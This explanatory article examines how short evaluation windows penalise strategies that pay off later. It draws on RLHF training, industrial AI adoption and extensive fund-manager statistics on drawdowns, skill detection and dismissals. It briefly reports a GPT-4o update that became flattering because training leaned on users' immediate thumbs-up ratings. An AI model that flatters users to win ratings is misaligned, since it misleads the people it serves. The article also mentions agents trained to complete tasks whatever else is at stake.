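# How short-term feedback can punish strategies that are right in the long run

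## How can feedback punish a strategy that is right?

Short-term feedback is information about a strategy's performance that people act on before most of the strategy's results are in. Investors act on it when they review a fund every quarter, and AI developers act on it when they score a model's reply as soon as the model produces it. This is usually sensible, because early results help predict later ones and nobody can wait forever. But some strategies do badly at first and well later, and people who judge them by their early results will drop them for something worse.

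A *strategy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, call this a *policy*. A *training signal* is any score, rating, reward or keep-or-drop decision that changes which strategy is used next, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply or a letter ending a fund manager's contract. The *horizon* is the length of time over which results matter to whoever set the task. The *evaluation window* is the length of time over which a judge counts results before deciding. The *correct strategy* is the one with the highest expected total result over the horizon, however it performs in a shorter window. This matches the usual definition in the field. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the best policy as the one that maximises the expected sum of rewards from the first step to the last. "Expected"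 means averaged over chance outcomes, so a correct strategy can still lose on a particular occasion.

### How a training signal changes an AI model

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its strategy to earn more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It earns 1 point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings widely. Over many trials, it becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward, until it heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm. This is an easy case because the reward follows the right action within minutes.

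Nobody can write down such a simple reward for a good answer to a question, so chatbot developers use people's opinions instead. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. In the standard version, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer are a complete episode, and the next prompt does not depend on the answer. The evaluation window is therefore a single reply, and anything that happens to the user the next day can affect training only through the rater's guess about it.

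OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become flattering. OpenAI's training relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

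### A worked example

Strategy A earns 1 point a week. Strategy B loses 2 points a week for ten weeks and earns 4 points a week from then on. After *t* weeks A has *t* points, and from week ten onwards B has −20 + 4(*t* − 10), which is 4*t* − 60. The two totals are equal when *t* is 20.

| End of week | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −10 |
| 10 | 10 | −20 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
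| 52 | 52 | 148 |

Over a year, B is the correct strategy because it scores 96 points more than A. But a judge who adds up the points from the start and stops before week 20 will pick A. Better measurement would not prevent this, because the judge's figures are already accurate.

B looks worst at the end of week ten, when it trails by 30 points, but by then it has taken all its losses. Someone who switches to A then and runs it for the remaining 42 weeks ends the year with 22 points, less than either strategy would have earned if used for the whole year.

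Which strategy is correct depends on the horizon. If the task ends after 15 weeks, A wins by 15 points to 0 and the impatient judge is right. The judgment also depends on when the window starts. A judge who looks only at the latest four weeks prefers A up to week 11, sees a tie in week 12 and prefers B from week 13 onwards. A short window doesn't hurt B once its early losses are over, provided someone has kept B running until then.

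### Three causes of apparent failure

A correct strategy can score badly because it really does do worse at first, because it has bad luck, or because the judge cannot see that it has reached a good position. The low score looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ enough that applying the wrong one wastes effort.

Real early losses are common in business. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the US Census Bureau, used data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. It found that firms using industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained later. It attributed the dip mainly to adjustment costs, which showed up in growing stocks of half-finished goods, spending on robots and job cuts. According to MIT Sloan, the business school, adopters tended to overtake non-adopters in both productivity and market share over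 those four years. A review after the first year would have found many adopters while their productivity was still down.

AI agents make the same mistake when they plan for themselves. *SidConArena* (2026) describes a trading and bargaining game in which a good player invests early, lets production compound and converts it into points at the end. In a typical failure, the agent saves resources, keeps its stocks balanced and makes no illegal moves. Each turn looks defensible, but the agent reaches the late game with too little productive capacity to score. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) reports a related effect in an economic simulator, a "reward-horizon inversion" in which an intervention that could plausibly steady the economy in the long run gets a worse score over a short period. This finding is about the scoring rule and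 does not establish that the intervention was right. In one scenario, changing the weights on inflation and output reversed the verdict.

When a strategy's early losses are real, the remedy is to judge it later, or to judge it against a forecast of those losses made at the outset. Foresight does not fully solve the problem. Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, show that even a rational learner who optimally balances trying new options against using known ones comes to prefer options that start high and decline over options of equal expected value that start low and improve. Judging later also has a drawback, because one score for a long run does not show which actions earned it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that when an AI agent fails a long task, dozens of correct steps can draw the same penalty as the single wrong step that came before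 them near the start.

A strategy can also have a good expected result every week and still get some poor results by chance. A skilled fund manager can trail the market for years this way. The harm comes when the person judging the strategy responds to poor results by trying it less, which leaves fewer later results to offset the bad luck. Denrell (2024) gives a simple example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner tries an option whose true average payoff is zero. After two tries, the learner takes ten more if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. If the first two results average +1, the ten further results, worth zero on average, bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single further result brings the expected final average up only to −2/3. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, about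 59% of learners end with an average below zero, and the mean of all learners' averages is −0.141.

The bias in this example comes entirely from collecting less data after a poor start, not from misreading the data. It disappears if the learner fixes the number of tries in advance. The remedy for bad luck is therefore more independent results, which need not take longer if several copies of the strategy can run at once. A fixed number of tries can take a lot of resources, though, and Denrell accepts that it makes little sense to keep testing an option that is plainly far worse than the rest.

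More time and more results will not help a judge who cannot see the relevant facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which customers had to ask an AI assistant about product features hidden from them. One version of the assistant was trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, and another on hindsight feedback, given after the rater had seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied the training ratings, and 200 people then tried the finished assistants. Immediately after the conversation, they rated the two versions almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained on hindsight feedback. After they learned whether the product met their needs, the scores were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively.

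The better assistant in that experiment had already done its job, but the customers lacked the information to notice. It had no early losses to recover and no bad luck. More ratings of the same immediate kind would have measured the wrong thing more precisely. It helps to show the judge more, such as the consequences or a good simulation of them, but ordinary RLHF rarely does. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that RLHF raters make quick comparisons during the interaction, and that no one measures how the answers work when someone acts on them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, adds a commercial reason: single-session ratings are cheap, while developers seldom measure longer-run outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals.

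Real cases often mix these causes, and people inside an organisation may misjudge which one they face. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman studied one firm's attempts to improve two of its main business processes. They found that success depended on how managers explained poor performance, combined with the delay between investing in an improvement and seeing the reward.

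### Selection and adaptation

Feedback can remove a correct strategy by *selection*, when the judge drops it for another, or by *adaptation*, when whoever is being judged changes behaviour to avoid being dropped. Suppose a manager running B expects a review in week ten and switches to A after week six. The year then ends with 34 points, compared with 148 for staying with B. Nobody has been dismissed, so a list of dismissals would not show the loss.

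This makes adaptation harder to detect than selection. Selection leaves a record, so an investigator can ask what the discarded strategy would have earned. But when managers adapt and all abandon B before the review, B has no later results to examine, and the judge may conclude that competent people choose A.

The ordinary update in reinforcement learning is closer to selection, since it makes low-scoring actions less likely without the program having to anticipate its score. The two effects can still lead to the same behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses agents in a test environment that always rewards completing the task, however much else is at stake. Because selection responds only to what agents do, it favours those that always take the task action, whatever objectives their designers gave them. Agents that adapt to the test environment are pushed towards the same behaviour.

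### The opposite error

Suppose strategy C loses 2 points every week indefinitely. For the first ten weeks its record is identical to B's, and its backers can also argue that they are right but early. After a year, C has lost 104 points.

How patient a judge should be depends on how likely the strategy is to be B and on whether the judge can stop early. Suppose the judge must choose between A and an untried strategy that is either B or C. If the choice binds for the whole year, B gains 96 points over A and C loses 156, so the untried strategy is worth choosing only if the chance that it is B is above about 62%. If the judge can look at week 11, when B would first score +4, and switch to A on seeing another −2, C loses only 33 points and the required chance falls to about 26%. A backer who names the date at which results should turn therefore greatly limits the loss that patience risks. If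 the backer names no date, the same request for patience would protect C as much as B.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, found a trade-off in their models of learning and competition. Slower or less precise adaptation gives options that start badly a better chance, but it also makes people more likely to persist with options that are poor in both the short and long run.

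*The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) followed an AI-guided search in which new candidates often scored below the best one so far, and more than half of these setbacks never led to a candidate that beat it. A later descendant beat the earlier best in 39.9% of cases when the program guiding the search received credit only for immediate results, and in 48.0% when it received credit over a longer path. In the factory data, McElheran and colleagues found stronger growth among early adopters only if they got through the initial losses, so a firm still taking those losses cannot assume that it will grow faster too.

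Training can also make AI agents too persistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents that do computer tasks by typing commands. On one text-editing task, an agent trained on shorter runs succeeded in five of eight attempts, while one trained on runs twice as long succeeded in three of eight and took nearly twice as many steps. Eight attempts are too few to show how large the effect is, but the failed runs on another task are clearer evidence of the problem. In those runs, the agent trained on longer runs often had a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw and broke the program while trying to fix the flaw.

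### Why fund management is useful evidence

Most organisations that drop a strategy never find out what it would have earned. Fund management is a partial exception, because performance records cover many managers over decades, and large clients such as pension funds record whom they dismissed and whom they hired instead. Researchers can often follow both managers afterwards, which comes close to watching the dropped strategy and its replacement run side by side.

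The comparison between fund managers and AI training has limits. Managers know that clients are judging them and have careers to protect, so their records reflect how they adapt to that pressure as well as how skilled they are. A simple learning program like the thermostat's doesn't know it is being judged, although it is less clear how far that holds for advanced AI models. Markets also react to what managers do. When enough investors copy a profitable strategy, their buying raises prices and lowers the strategy's later returns, so even a long record of past results may be a poor guide to future ones. Something similar may happen to an AI agent that bargains with other agents, but not to a model solving a mathematics problem, because the correct answer stays the same however many models find it.

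## How long must one watch to tell a good strategy from a bad one?

Fund management allows a fairly exact answer, because clients can compare a fund with a market index every month. A fund's *excess return* is its return minus that of the index. The *tracking error* is the standard deviation of the excess return, usually per year. The *information ratio* is the average yearly excess return divided by the tracking error, and it measures skill relative to noise. A manager who beats the index by 2.5 percentage points a year on average, with a tracking error of 5 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. A client who can choose only between this manager and the index should choose the manager, even though the manager's record will often be worse than the index's.

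### How often a skilled manager trails

Suppose that each year's excess return is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The manager's expected lead over the index then grows in proportion to time. The standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad years partly cancel out. After four years the manager in the example has an expected lead of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After 16 years the figures are 40 and 20. Measured in standard deviations, the expected lead after T years is IR × √T, where IR is the information ratio. The chance that the manager is behind the index at that point is therefore

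Φ(−IR × √T),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| Information ratio | Behind after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 36% | 33% | 26% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 19% | 13% | 6% | 16 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% | 4 |

More frequent reviews make a good strategy look worse. A manager with a ratio of 0.5 trails in 40% of quarters, so a client who reviews results quarterly for five years can expect about eight of the twenty reviews to be disappointing.

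The last column shows how many years it takes for the expected t-statistic to reach 2. A t-statistic is an average result divided by its standard error, and researchers commonly treat a value of about 2 as good evidence, since a manager with no skill would exceed it only about 2% of the time. The expected t-statistic is again IR × √T, so the wait is (2/IR)² years, and halving the ratio quadruples the wait. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) does the same calculation for a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and gets about eleven years. The Sharpe ratio compares a strategy with a riskless asset instead of an index, but the formula is the same.

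Even these waits are too short to recognise skill reliably, because after 16 years the skilled manager's t-statistic averages 2 and so is below 2 about half the time. In *Certified Alpha Capacity*, Bonacorsi (2026) derives the minimum record for a client who accepts a 5% chance of approving an unskilled manager and wants a 90% chance of approving a skilled one. The minimum in years is 8.56 divided by the square of the ratio, or about 34 years for a ratio of 0.5. The chance of approving a skilled manager is called the test's power, and López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list neglect of power among the recurring errors in judging investment skill.

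Both a career and a strategy's edge may last less than 34 years. If the edge fades as competitors copy the strategy, each year adds less evidence than the one before, and the total cannot exceed a fixed limit. Bonacorsi's formulas imply that an edge that starts at 0.5 and fades exponentially must take at least 47 years to halve if its record is ever to meet the 5% and 90% standard. A strategy whose edge halves in ten years would have at most a 38% chance of approval, however long the client watched.

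Clients benefit from being allowed to decide early. Suppose a strategy keeps a ratio of 0.5 for just under 35 years and then stops working. A client who waits for the full 34 years of evidence gets, on average, about four months of use from the strategy before it fails. Bonacorsi shows that adding a decision point halfway through raises that average to more than six years at the same error rates, because strong early results can justify immediate approval.

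Time matters only because a single fund produces evidence slowly. Gencay points out that a firm making thousands of trades a day can gather the same evidence in months. Running sixteen copies of a strategy for one year can also replace running one copy for sixteen years, but only if the copies face different circumstances. Sixteen funds that hold much the same shares don't meet this condition, because they will all do badly in the same year.

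### Dismissal after a fall

Few clients calculate t-statistics before they act. Suppose instead that a client dismisses a manager after a 10% *drawdown* relative to the index, meaning that the manager has lost 10 points of lead since the highest lead so far. Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time until this first happens to a random walk with a steady upward or downward drift:

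(σ² × e^(2μa/σ²) − σ² − 2μa) / (2μ²)

Here μ is the average yearly excess return, σ is the tracking error and a is the drawdown that triggers dismissal. With μ = 0.025, σ = 0.05 and a = 0.10, the exponent 2μa/σ² is 2 and the expected time to dismissal is 8.8 years. For a manager with no skill, μ is zero, the formula reduces to a²/σ², and the expected time is 4 years. The table also includes a stricter and a looser dismissal rule, and a manager who trails the index by 1 percentage point a year.

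| Drawdown that triggers dismissal | Average years, manager who adds 2.5% a year | No skill | Loses 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 15% | 32.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Under the 5% rule, everyone leaves within about a year and a half, so it barely separates skilled managers from unskilled ones. The 15% rule separates them well, but the client pays an unskilled manager for nine years. No threshold avoids both problems, because the client has only one noisy record to judge by.

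Individual results also vary widely around the averages. In the same model, the 10% rule dismisses about 41% of the skilled managers within five years, along with 73% of the unskilled ones. Most of the skilled managers are ahead of the index when they are dismissed. Landriault and colleagues show that the peak before the fall that triggers dismissal follows an exponential distribution. For a manager who adds 2.5% a year, that peak averages 32 points, so the average lead at dismissal is 22 points, and 73% of such managers have beaten the index since the client hired them. A drawdown rule does not take that lead into account, because it measures only the distance from the peak.

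Long drawdowns are as normal as deep ones. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, find that ten years after it starts, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of having gone at least the last seven years without a new high. They suggest treating a drawdown that had less than a 5% chance of occurring as a warning to lower the estimate of the strategy's skill, but note that their test cannot distinguish bad luck from an estimate that was too high to begin with.

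All these figures assume constant skill, constant tracking error, and independent, normally distributed returns. The dismissal times also assume that the client watches continuously and never makes an exception. Real returns break these assumptions, usually in ways that make falls worse. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, began by simulating the simple model. With a ratio of 0.5, the typical worst drawdown over five years was 1.78 times the yearly standard deviation, and one run in ten reached 2.96 times. If tracking error is 5 points, those are falls of about 9% and 15%.

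Landolfi then varied the pattern of returns, using a ratio of 1 over three years. For strategies that earn small steady gains and occasionally lose heavily, the one-in-ten drawdown was 32% deeper than in the simple model. Having to estimate the ratio from three years of data made it 23% deeper, and a moderate tendency for good and bad spells to persist doubled it. Nearly all of the doubling arose because daily swings understate the spread of results over several years when spells persist, so a client who sets a threshold from daily data will set it too tight. When Landolfi matched the spread over three years instead, persistence made the drawdowns shallower.

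### The case for dismissing anyway

A client can sensibly dismiss a manager without proof that the manager is unskilled, even though the arithmetic so far seems to favour patience. The client needs only a better alternative, and whether one exists depends on how common skill is.

Suppose that 10% of managers have an information ratio of 0.5 and the other 90% have no skill. Out of 1,000 managers, 100 are skilled, and 19 of them will trail the index over three years combined. Of the 900 unskilled managers, 450 will trail. So only 19 of the 469 who trail are skilled, or about 4%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. A manager who trails in each of the three years separately is even less likely to be skilled, with a probability of about 2.5%.

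The size of the shortfall matters too. For a manager with a tracking error of 5 points, the chance of being skilled falls from 10% to 7% after exactly matching the index over three years, and to under 3% after finishing 10 points behind.

The same reasoning partly justifies the 10% drawdown rule, even though the rule dismisses two in five skilled managers within five years. If only 10% of managers were skilled to begin with, about 94% of those dismissed are unskilled, and the skilled share of those who remain rises to 19%.

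A different base rate can reverse the decision. Suppose the active manager charges half a percentage point a year more than an index fund, and a skilled manager adds 2.5 points a year before fees. The extra fee is then worth paying only if the manager has a more than 20% chance of being skilled.

| Share of managers with skill | Chance of skill after trailing for three years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
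| 10% | 4% | Index fund, even before the bad results |
| 25% | 11% | Index fund |
| 50% | 28% | Keep the manager |
| 90% | 78% | Keep the manager |

The break-even point is a pool in which 39% of managers are skilled. Two clients can therefore see the same three bad years, reason correctly, and reach opposite decisions if one chose from a pool above that point and the other from a pool below it.

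In this model, replacing a manager who has trailed with another from the same pool always raises the expected return, because a manager who has trailed is less likely to be skilled than one picked at random. If 10% of managers are skilled, the gain is only about 0.15 percentage points a year, which the cost of changing managers could easily wipe out. The model does not cover the returns that followed real dismissals.

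Clients who wait for statistical proof that a fund manager lacks skill may wait 20 to 25 years if the manager trails by 1 point a year with a tracking error of 5%, according to Actuarial Post's *Judging Fund Manager Performance*. Statistical proof of skill is also weaker than it looks. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* warns against confusing a p-value, the chance that an unskilled manager would do at least this well, with the chance that the manager is unskilled. If 10% of the managers in a pool are skilled, one with a t-statistic above 2 after 16 years has a 71% chance of being skilled, not the 98% that this confusion would suggest.

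Nobody can observe the true base rate of skilled managers, but recent results do not suggest that it is high. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) found that 25% of active funds in the United States survived and beat comparable index funds over the ten years to June 2026, including 13% of funds that buy shares in large American companies and 45% of bond funds. A pool of managers with no skill could produce roughly the overall figure, because an unskilled manager who costs clients 1 percentage point a year more than an index fund, with a tracking error of 5 points, still has a 26% chance of being ahead after ten years. Fees seem to matter, since 33% of the cheapest fifth of funds succeeded, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth.

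### What the records of real funds show

Kowara and Kaplan (2018), in *How Long Can a Good Fund Underperform?*, asked how long funds that eventually beat their index spend trailing it. They compared the monthly returns, before fees, of 5,500 actively managed share funds from North America, Europe and developed Asia outside Japan with those of a suitable index from January 2003 to December 2017. For each fund that beat its index over the full 15 years, they found the longest run of consecutive months over which its total return was below the index's. For each fund that trailed its index over the full period, they found the longest run over which its total return was above the index's. They reported runs that had ended before December 2017 separately from those still going.

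| Result over 15 years | Run had ended: funds | Average length | Run still going: funds | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the index | 2,893 | 106 months | 897 | 133 months |
| Trailed the index | 1,164 | 132 months | 546 | 145 months |

The average eventual winner had a losing run of around 9 years or more, and the average eventual loser had a winning run of 11 years or more. Kowara and Kaplan conclude that a track record as long as 11 years can mislead in either direction. The finding about losers gets less attention, but an investor who trusted them during their good decade made as real a mistake as one who abandoned the eventual winners.

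The lengths are startling partly because of how the measure works. A period of 180 months contains 16,290 different runs of consecutive months, and the measure is the length of the longest one that meets the condition. A fund that loses 12 points to the index in its first year and then gains 1 point a year on it for fourteen years finishes 2 points ahead. Its longest losing run still lasts almost 13 years, although it beat the index in every year except the first.

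The same feature makes the total loss over a longest run small, about the size of one good month, because one more month at the beginning or end would usually turn the run into a winning one. A small total loss does not imply small drawdowns during the run, though Kowara and Kaplan infer that it does. The imaginary fund was 12 points behind after its first year, and a client with a 10% drawdown rule would have left.

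Their figures for shorter windows are closer to what a client experiences. The winning funds beat the index in about 65% of three-year periods. Under the formula at the start of this section, a fund with a ratio of 0.5 would beat it in 81% of them, and a rate of 65% corresponds to a ratio of only about 0.22. The conversion is rough because it treats a varied group of funds as one typical fund. But if it is roughly right, a typical winner in the sample would need about 80 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

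To check whether their results depended on the period studied, the two researchers simulated 10,000 managers at each of several skill levels. Among managers who beat the index over 15 years, completed losing runs averaged 115 months for those who had a 75% chance of beating it and 129 months for those with no skill. The small gap suggests that the length of a losing run is weak evidence of whether a manager has skill. In a longer simulation, managers with a 95% chance of beating the index over any 15 years still had an average losing run of 25 years at some point in a century.

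Kowara and Kaplan included only funds with returns for all 180 months, which leaves out funds that closed or merged along the way. They doubt that this changed the results. But closures can follow poor performance, and the study cannot show how many of the missing funds would have recovered, which matters for decisions about dismissal. The omission also helps explain why 69% of these funds beat their index, a far higher rate than Morningstar's 25%, which counts closed funds as failures and deducts fees.

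To remove the question of skill, Wesley Gray, who runs an investment firm, used perfect hindsight to build an imaginary portfolio in *Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor*. Every fifth January from 1927 to 2012, he filled it with the 10% of the 500 largest American companies whose shares would do best over the next five years. It earned 29% a year to the end of 2016, against 10% for the S&P 500 index, but at one point it had lost 76% of its value.

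The 76% fall is less damaging than the article's title implies. It came between August 1929 and May 1932, and the S&P 500's own worst fall was 85%, so a client who compared the portfolio with the index would have had no reason to complain. A second version, which also bet against the worst future performers, supports the argument better. Alpha Architect, Gray's firm, reports that this version earned 46% a year and still trailed the index by 50 percentage points or more over some one-year periods. Gaps that large could well have led clients to leave a real manager, though the exercise involved no clients and the dismissals are Gray's guess. Alpha Architect sells actively managed funds and benefits when investors are patient with them. The calculation does show that an investor who knows for certain where prices will be in five years can still have a bad year before then.

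### Short records also reward luck

A short record can make a worthless strategy look excellent, and the risk grows with the number of strategies someone tries. If 100 people each toss a coin ten times, the best score will look impressive even though it is due to luck.

Gencay tested this with an AI agent, a language model that proposed 100 strategies for trading large American companies' shares. A program scored the strategies on data from 2017 to 2021, and Gencay kept the data from 2022 to 2025 hidden from the search. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the 2017 to 2021 data, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares. On the hidden data its ratio was 0.18, and it made 4.7% in four years, while holding the shares made 40.8%.

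A correction for the number of strategies tried would have given a warning before anyone looked at the hidden data. The method, which Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014 as the deflated Sharpe ratio, starts from the score that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The expression in square brackets is 1.57 for 10 strategies, 2.53 for 100 and 3.86 for 10,000. A strategy has to beat the threshold, rather than zero, by a margin that depends on the length and shape of its record.

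The value of s depends on the length of the record. For strategies with no skill, the yearly Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard deviation of about 1/√T. The highest ratio among 100 such strategies therefore averages 2.53 after one year, 1.13 after five years and 0.57 after twenty. When a client picks the top performer after one year, luck alone can produce a top score that very few skilled managers will match. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports an extreme case in which, after 545 trials and with only 139 days of test data, the threshold was 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year.

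In Gencay's experiment, the threshold rose to 1.21 by the end of the search. The best strategy scored 1.69, which was above the threshold, but the corrected test gave a probability of 0.86, below the 0.95 that Gencay required. A single strategy named in advance needs no such correction, because N is 1. Researchers therefore have a reason to commit to an idea before testing it or, if they don't, to keep a full list of what they tried. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes the minimum length of record needed to judge one strategy from the longer minimum needed after a search through many. The same selection problem arises when developers choose the best of many AI agents on a short test.

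The correction accounts only for luck. Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's prices, which a real trader would not have. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed the statistical tests because its results were consistent and not due to chance.

A profit on hidden data is also not enough to show skill. In a second set of tests, on funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, a portfolio with random weights made 23% over nine years. A well-documented strategy that follows price trends made 55% over the same period, but its t-statistic was only about 1.5.

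These strict standards can also reject strategies that work. When Gencay repeated the AI search five times on the American shares, the runs settled on similar strategies, and all five made money on the hidden data, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. None passed the corrected test. At those ratios, it takes roughly eight to twelve years of data to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and the hidden data covered only four. The strategies may have been good, or they may have risen with the market, since holding the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same four years.

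## Are fund managers dismissed at the wrong time?

Clients change fund managers regularly, though they would hardly ever do so if they waited for statistical proof. Most of the money involved belongs to institutions such as pension funds, endowments and foundations, which researchers call *plan sponsors*. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) reports that these institutions and sovereign wealth funds together held about $37 trillion at the end of 2018. Outside firms manage most of it.

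A sponsor's investment committee first decides how much to hold in each kind of asset, often with a consultant's help. It then invites firms to apply to manage one part, such as shares in small American companies. The committee or its consultant compares the applicants' past returns, staff, methods and fees, and asks a shortlist of perhaps two to five firms to present in person. Most pension funds typically evaluate managers over three years, according to Cornell, Hsu and Nanigian in *Does Past Performance Matter in Investment Manager Selection?* Luck can easily outweigh skill over such a short period.

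### What happened after real dismissals

The best-known study of these decisions, Goyal and Wahal's *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008), followed about 3,400 American plan sponsors from 1994 to 2003. The data covered 8,755 hiring decisions worth $627 billion, according to NAPA Net the Magazine, a trade magazine for retirement-plan advisers.

Sponsors hired managers who had recently done very well, but their outperformance mostly ended once they were hired. LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from a 2006 draft of the study. Managers hired to buy American shares had beaten their index by 12.0% over the three years before hiring, but beat it by only 0.7% over the three years after. Two groups did better. Managers of international shares had been 15.5% ahead before hiring and gained another 9.8% afterwards, and the largest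 sponsors' new managers gained 3.2%.

Sponsors dismissed managers for many reasons, including poor returns. After dismissal, these managers' excess returns were usually indistinguishable from zero and sometimes positive. In the draft, managers dismissed for poor returns beat the index by an average of 4.3% over the next three years.

To tell whether a sponsor gained by switching, we need to compare the old manager with the new one, which neither set of figures does. Goyal and Wahal made this comparison by matching dismissals with the hirings that replaced them, which they call round trips. NAPA, the advisers' association, reports the averages. Over the three years before the switch, the dismissed managers had an excess return of 2.03% and their replacements 11.55%. Over the three years after it, the dismissed managers did better than their replacements by 1.03 percentage points.

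The published paper concludes that the dismissed managers' excess returns would have been "no different" from those of the new ones. The 2006 draft was less careful and claimed, based on 660 matched decisions, that sponsors would have earned more by keeping the managers they fired. Many people retell the study as proof that sponsors fire managers at exactly the wrong time. AZ Big Media's *Changing Investment Management Firms Costly*, for instance, makes the same claim as the draft.

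The small difference in returns better supports a cautious conclusion. If each manager has a tracking error of 5 points a year and the two records are independent, the gap between them over three years has a standard deviation of about 12 points. With an average advantage of 1.03 points over that period, the dismissed manager beats the replacement about 53% of the time, so a sponsor who reversed every decision would have picked the better manager only slightly more often than by chance.

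So a lead of 9.5 points over three years was almost no help in predicting the next three, which is close to what sponsors should have expected. In the previous section's pool, where 10% of managers are skilled, a manager who is 11.55 points ahead after three years has about a 20% chance of being skilled, and one who is 2.03 points ahead has about a 9% chance. Switching from the second to the first should add only 0.8 points over the following three years. Even if half of all managers were skilled, the expected gain would be 1.7 points. LeCompte estimates that switching costs perhaps 1% to 2%, which would absorb most or all of either gain.

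The same result offers little evidence that patience earns higher returns. If old and new managers do equally well, a sponsor who keeps the old manager saves only the cost of switching.

A companion study by Goyal, Wahal and Jeffrey Busse, covering 6,260 institutional portfolios from 1991 to 2004, helps to explain why dismissing poor performers achieved so little. Among portfolios of American shares, strong performance lasted for up to a year, but poor performance did not persist. So a sponsor who dismisses a manager after a bad spell usually loses someone whose next few years would have been ordinary. The strongest performers also drew in new money, and their risk-adjusted returns fell sharply in the following year. Hiring successful managers may help to end their success, though the fall could also mean that their earlier returns were partly luck.

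### Newer evidence on hiring

The 2008 study compared new managers with the ones they replaced, while Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz compared new managers with others the sponsor could have hired. They studied 5,245 decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017, and for each decision they listed the other firms offering the same kind of investment at the time. These lists averaged 94 firms for shares and 72 for bonds.

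In the three years before hiring, the chosen managers had beaten the others on the list by 3.71 points. In the three years afterwards, they trailed the others by 0.93 points, with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Public pension plans account for the whole shortfall. The managers they chose trailed by 1.17 points, while those chosen by company plans, endowments and other sponsors did no better or worse than the alternatives.

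Connections, as well as past returns, helped managers get hired. Goyal and colleagues used a commercial database of professional relationships to identify managers connected to people at the sponsor, for example through shared boards or overlapping careers. Connected managers were about 18% more likely to win the contract than unconnected ones. A strong connection raised the chance by 69%, while moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised it by 29%. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between managers, and the effect was concentrated among small firms, which sponsors know least about. Both make it less likely that connections were simply a mark of better firms. Connected managers did not earn higher returns after hiring, and their fees were no lower.

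These findings weaken the idea that short records alone explain poor choices. A sponsor who stopped looking at three-year returns would still need another way to choose, and relying on personal acquaintance seems to work no better. Professional advice may not help much either. Swedroe, who has covered this research for investors in *Don't Buy Winners* and elsewhere, cites a study by Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez that found no evidence that consultants' recommendations add value.

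Cornell, Hsu and Nanigian make the strongest case that sponsors are wrong to replace recent losers with recent winners. They simulated investors who ranked American mutual funds by their returns over the past 36 months. One strategy bought the top tenth, another the middle and a third the bottom tenth. The data ran from 1994 to 2015 and included funds that later closed (Alpha Architect, 2017). The researchers left out funds with less than $1 billion and the most expensive tenth, because large institutions would be unlikely to hold them. Investors who bought the recent losers earned higher returns relative to the index than those who bought the recent winners.

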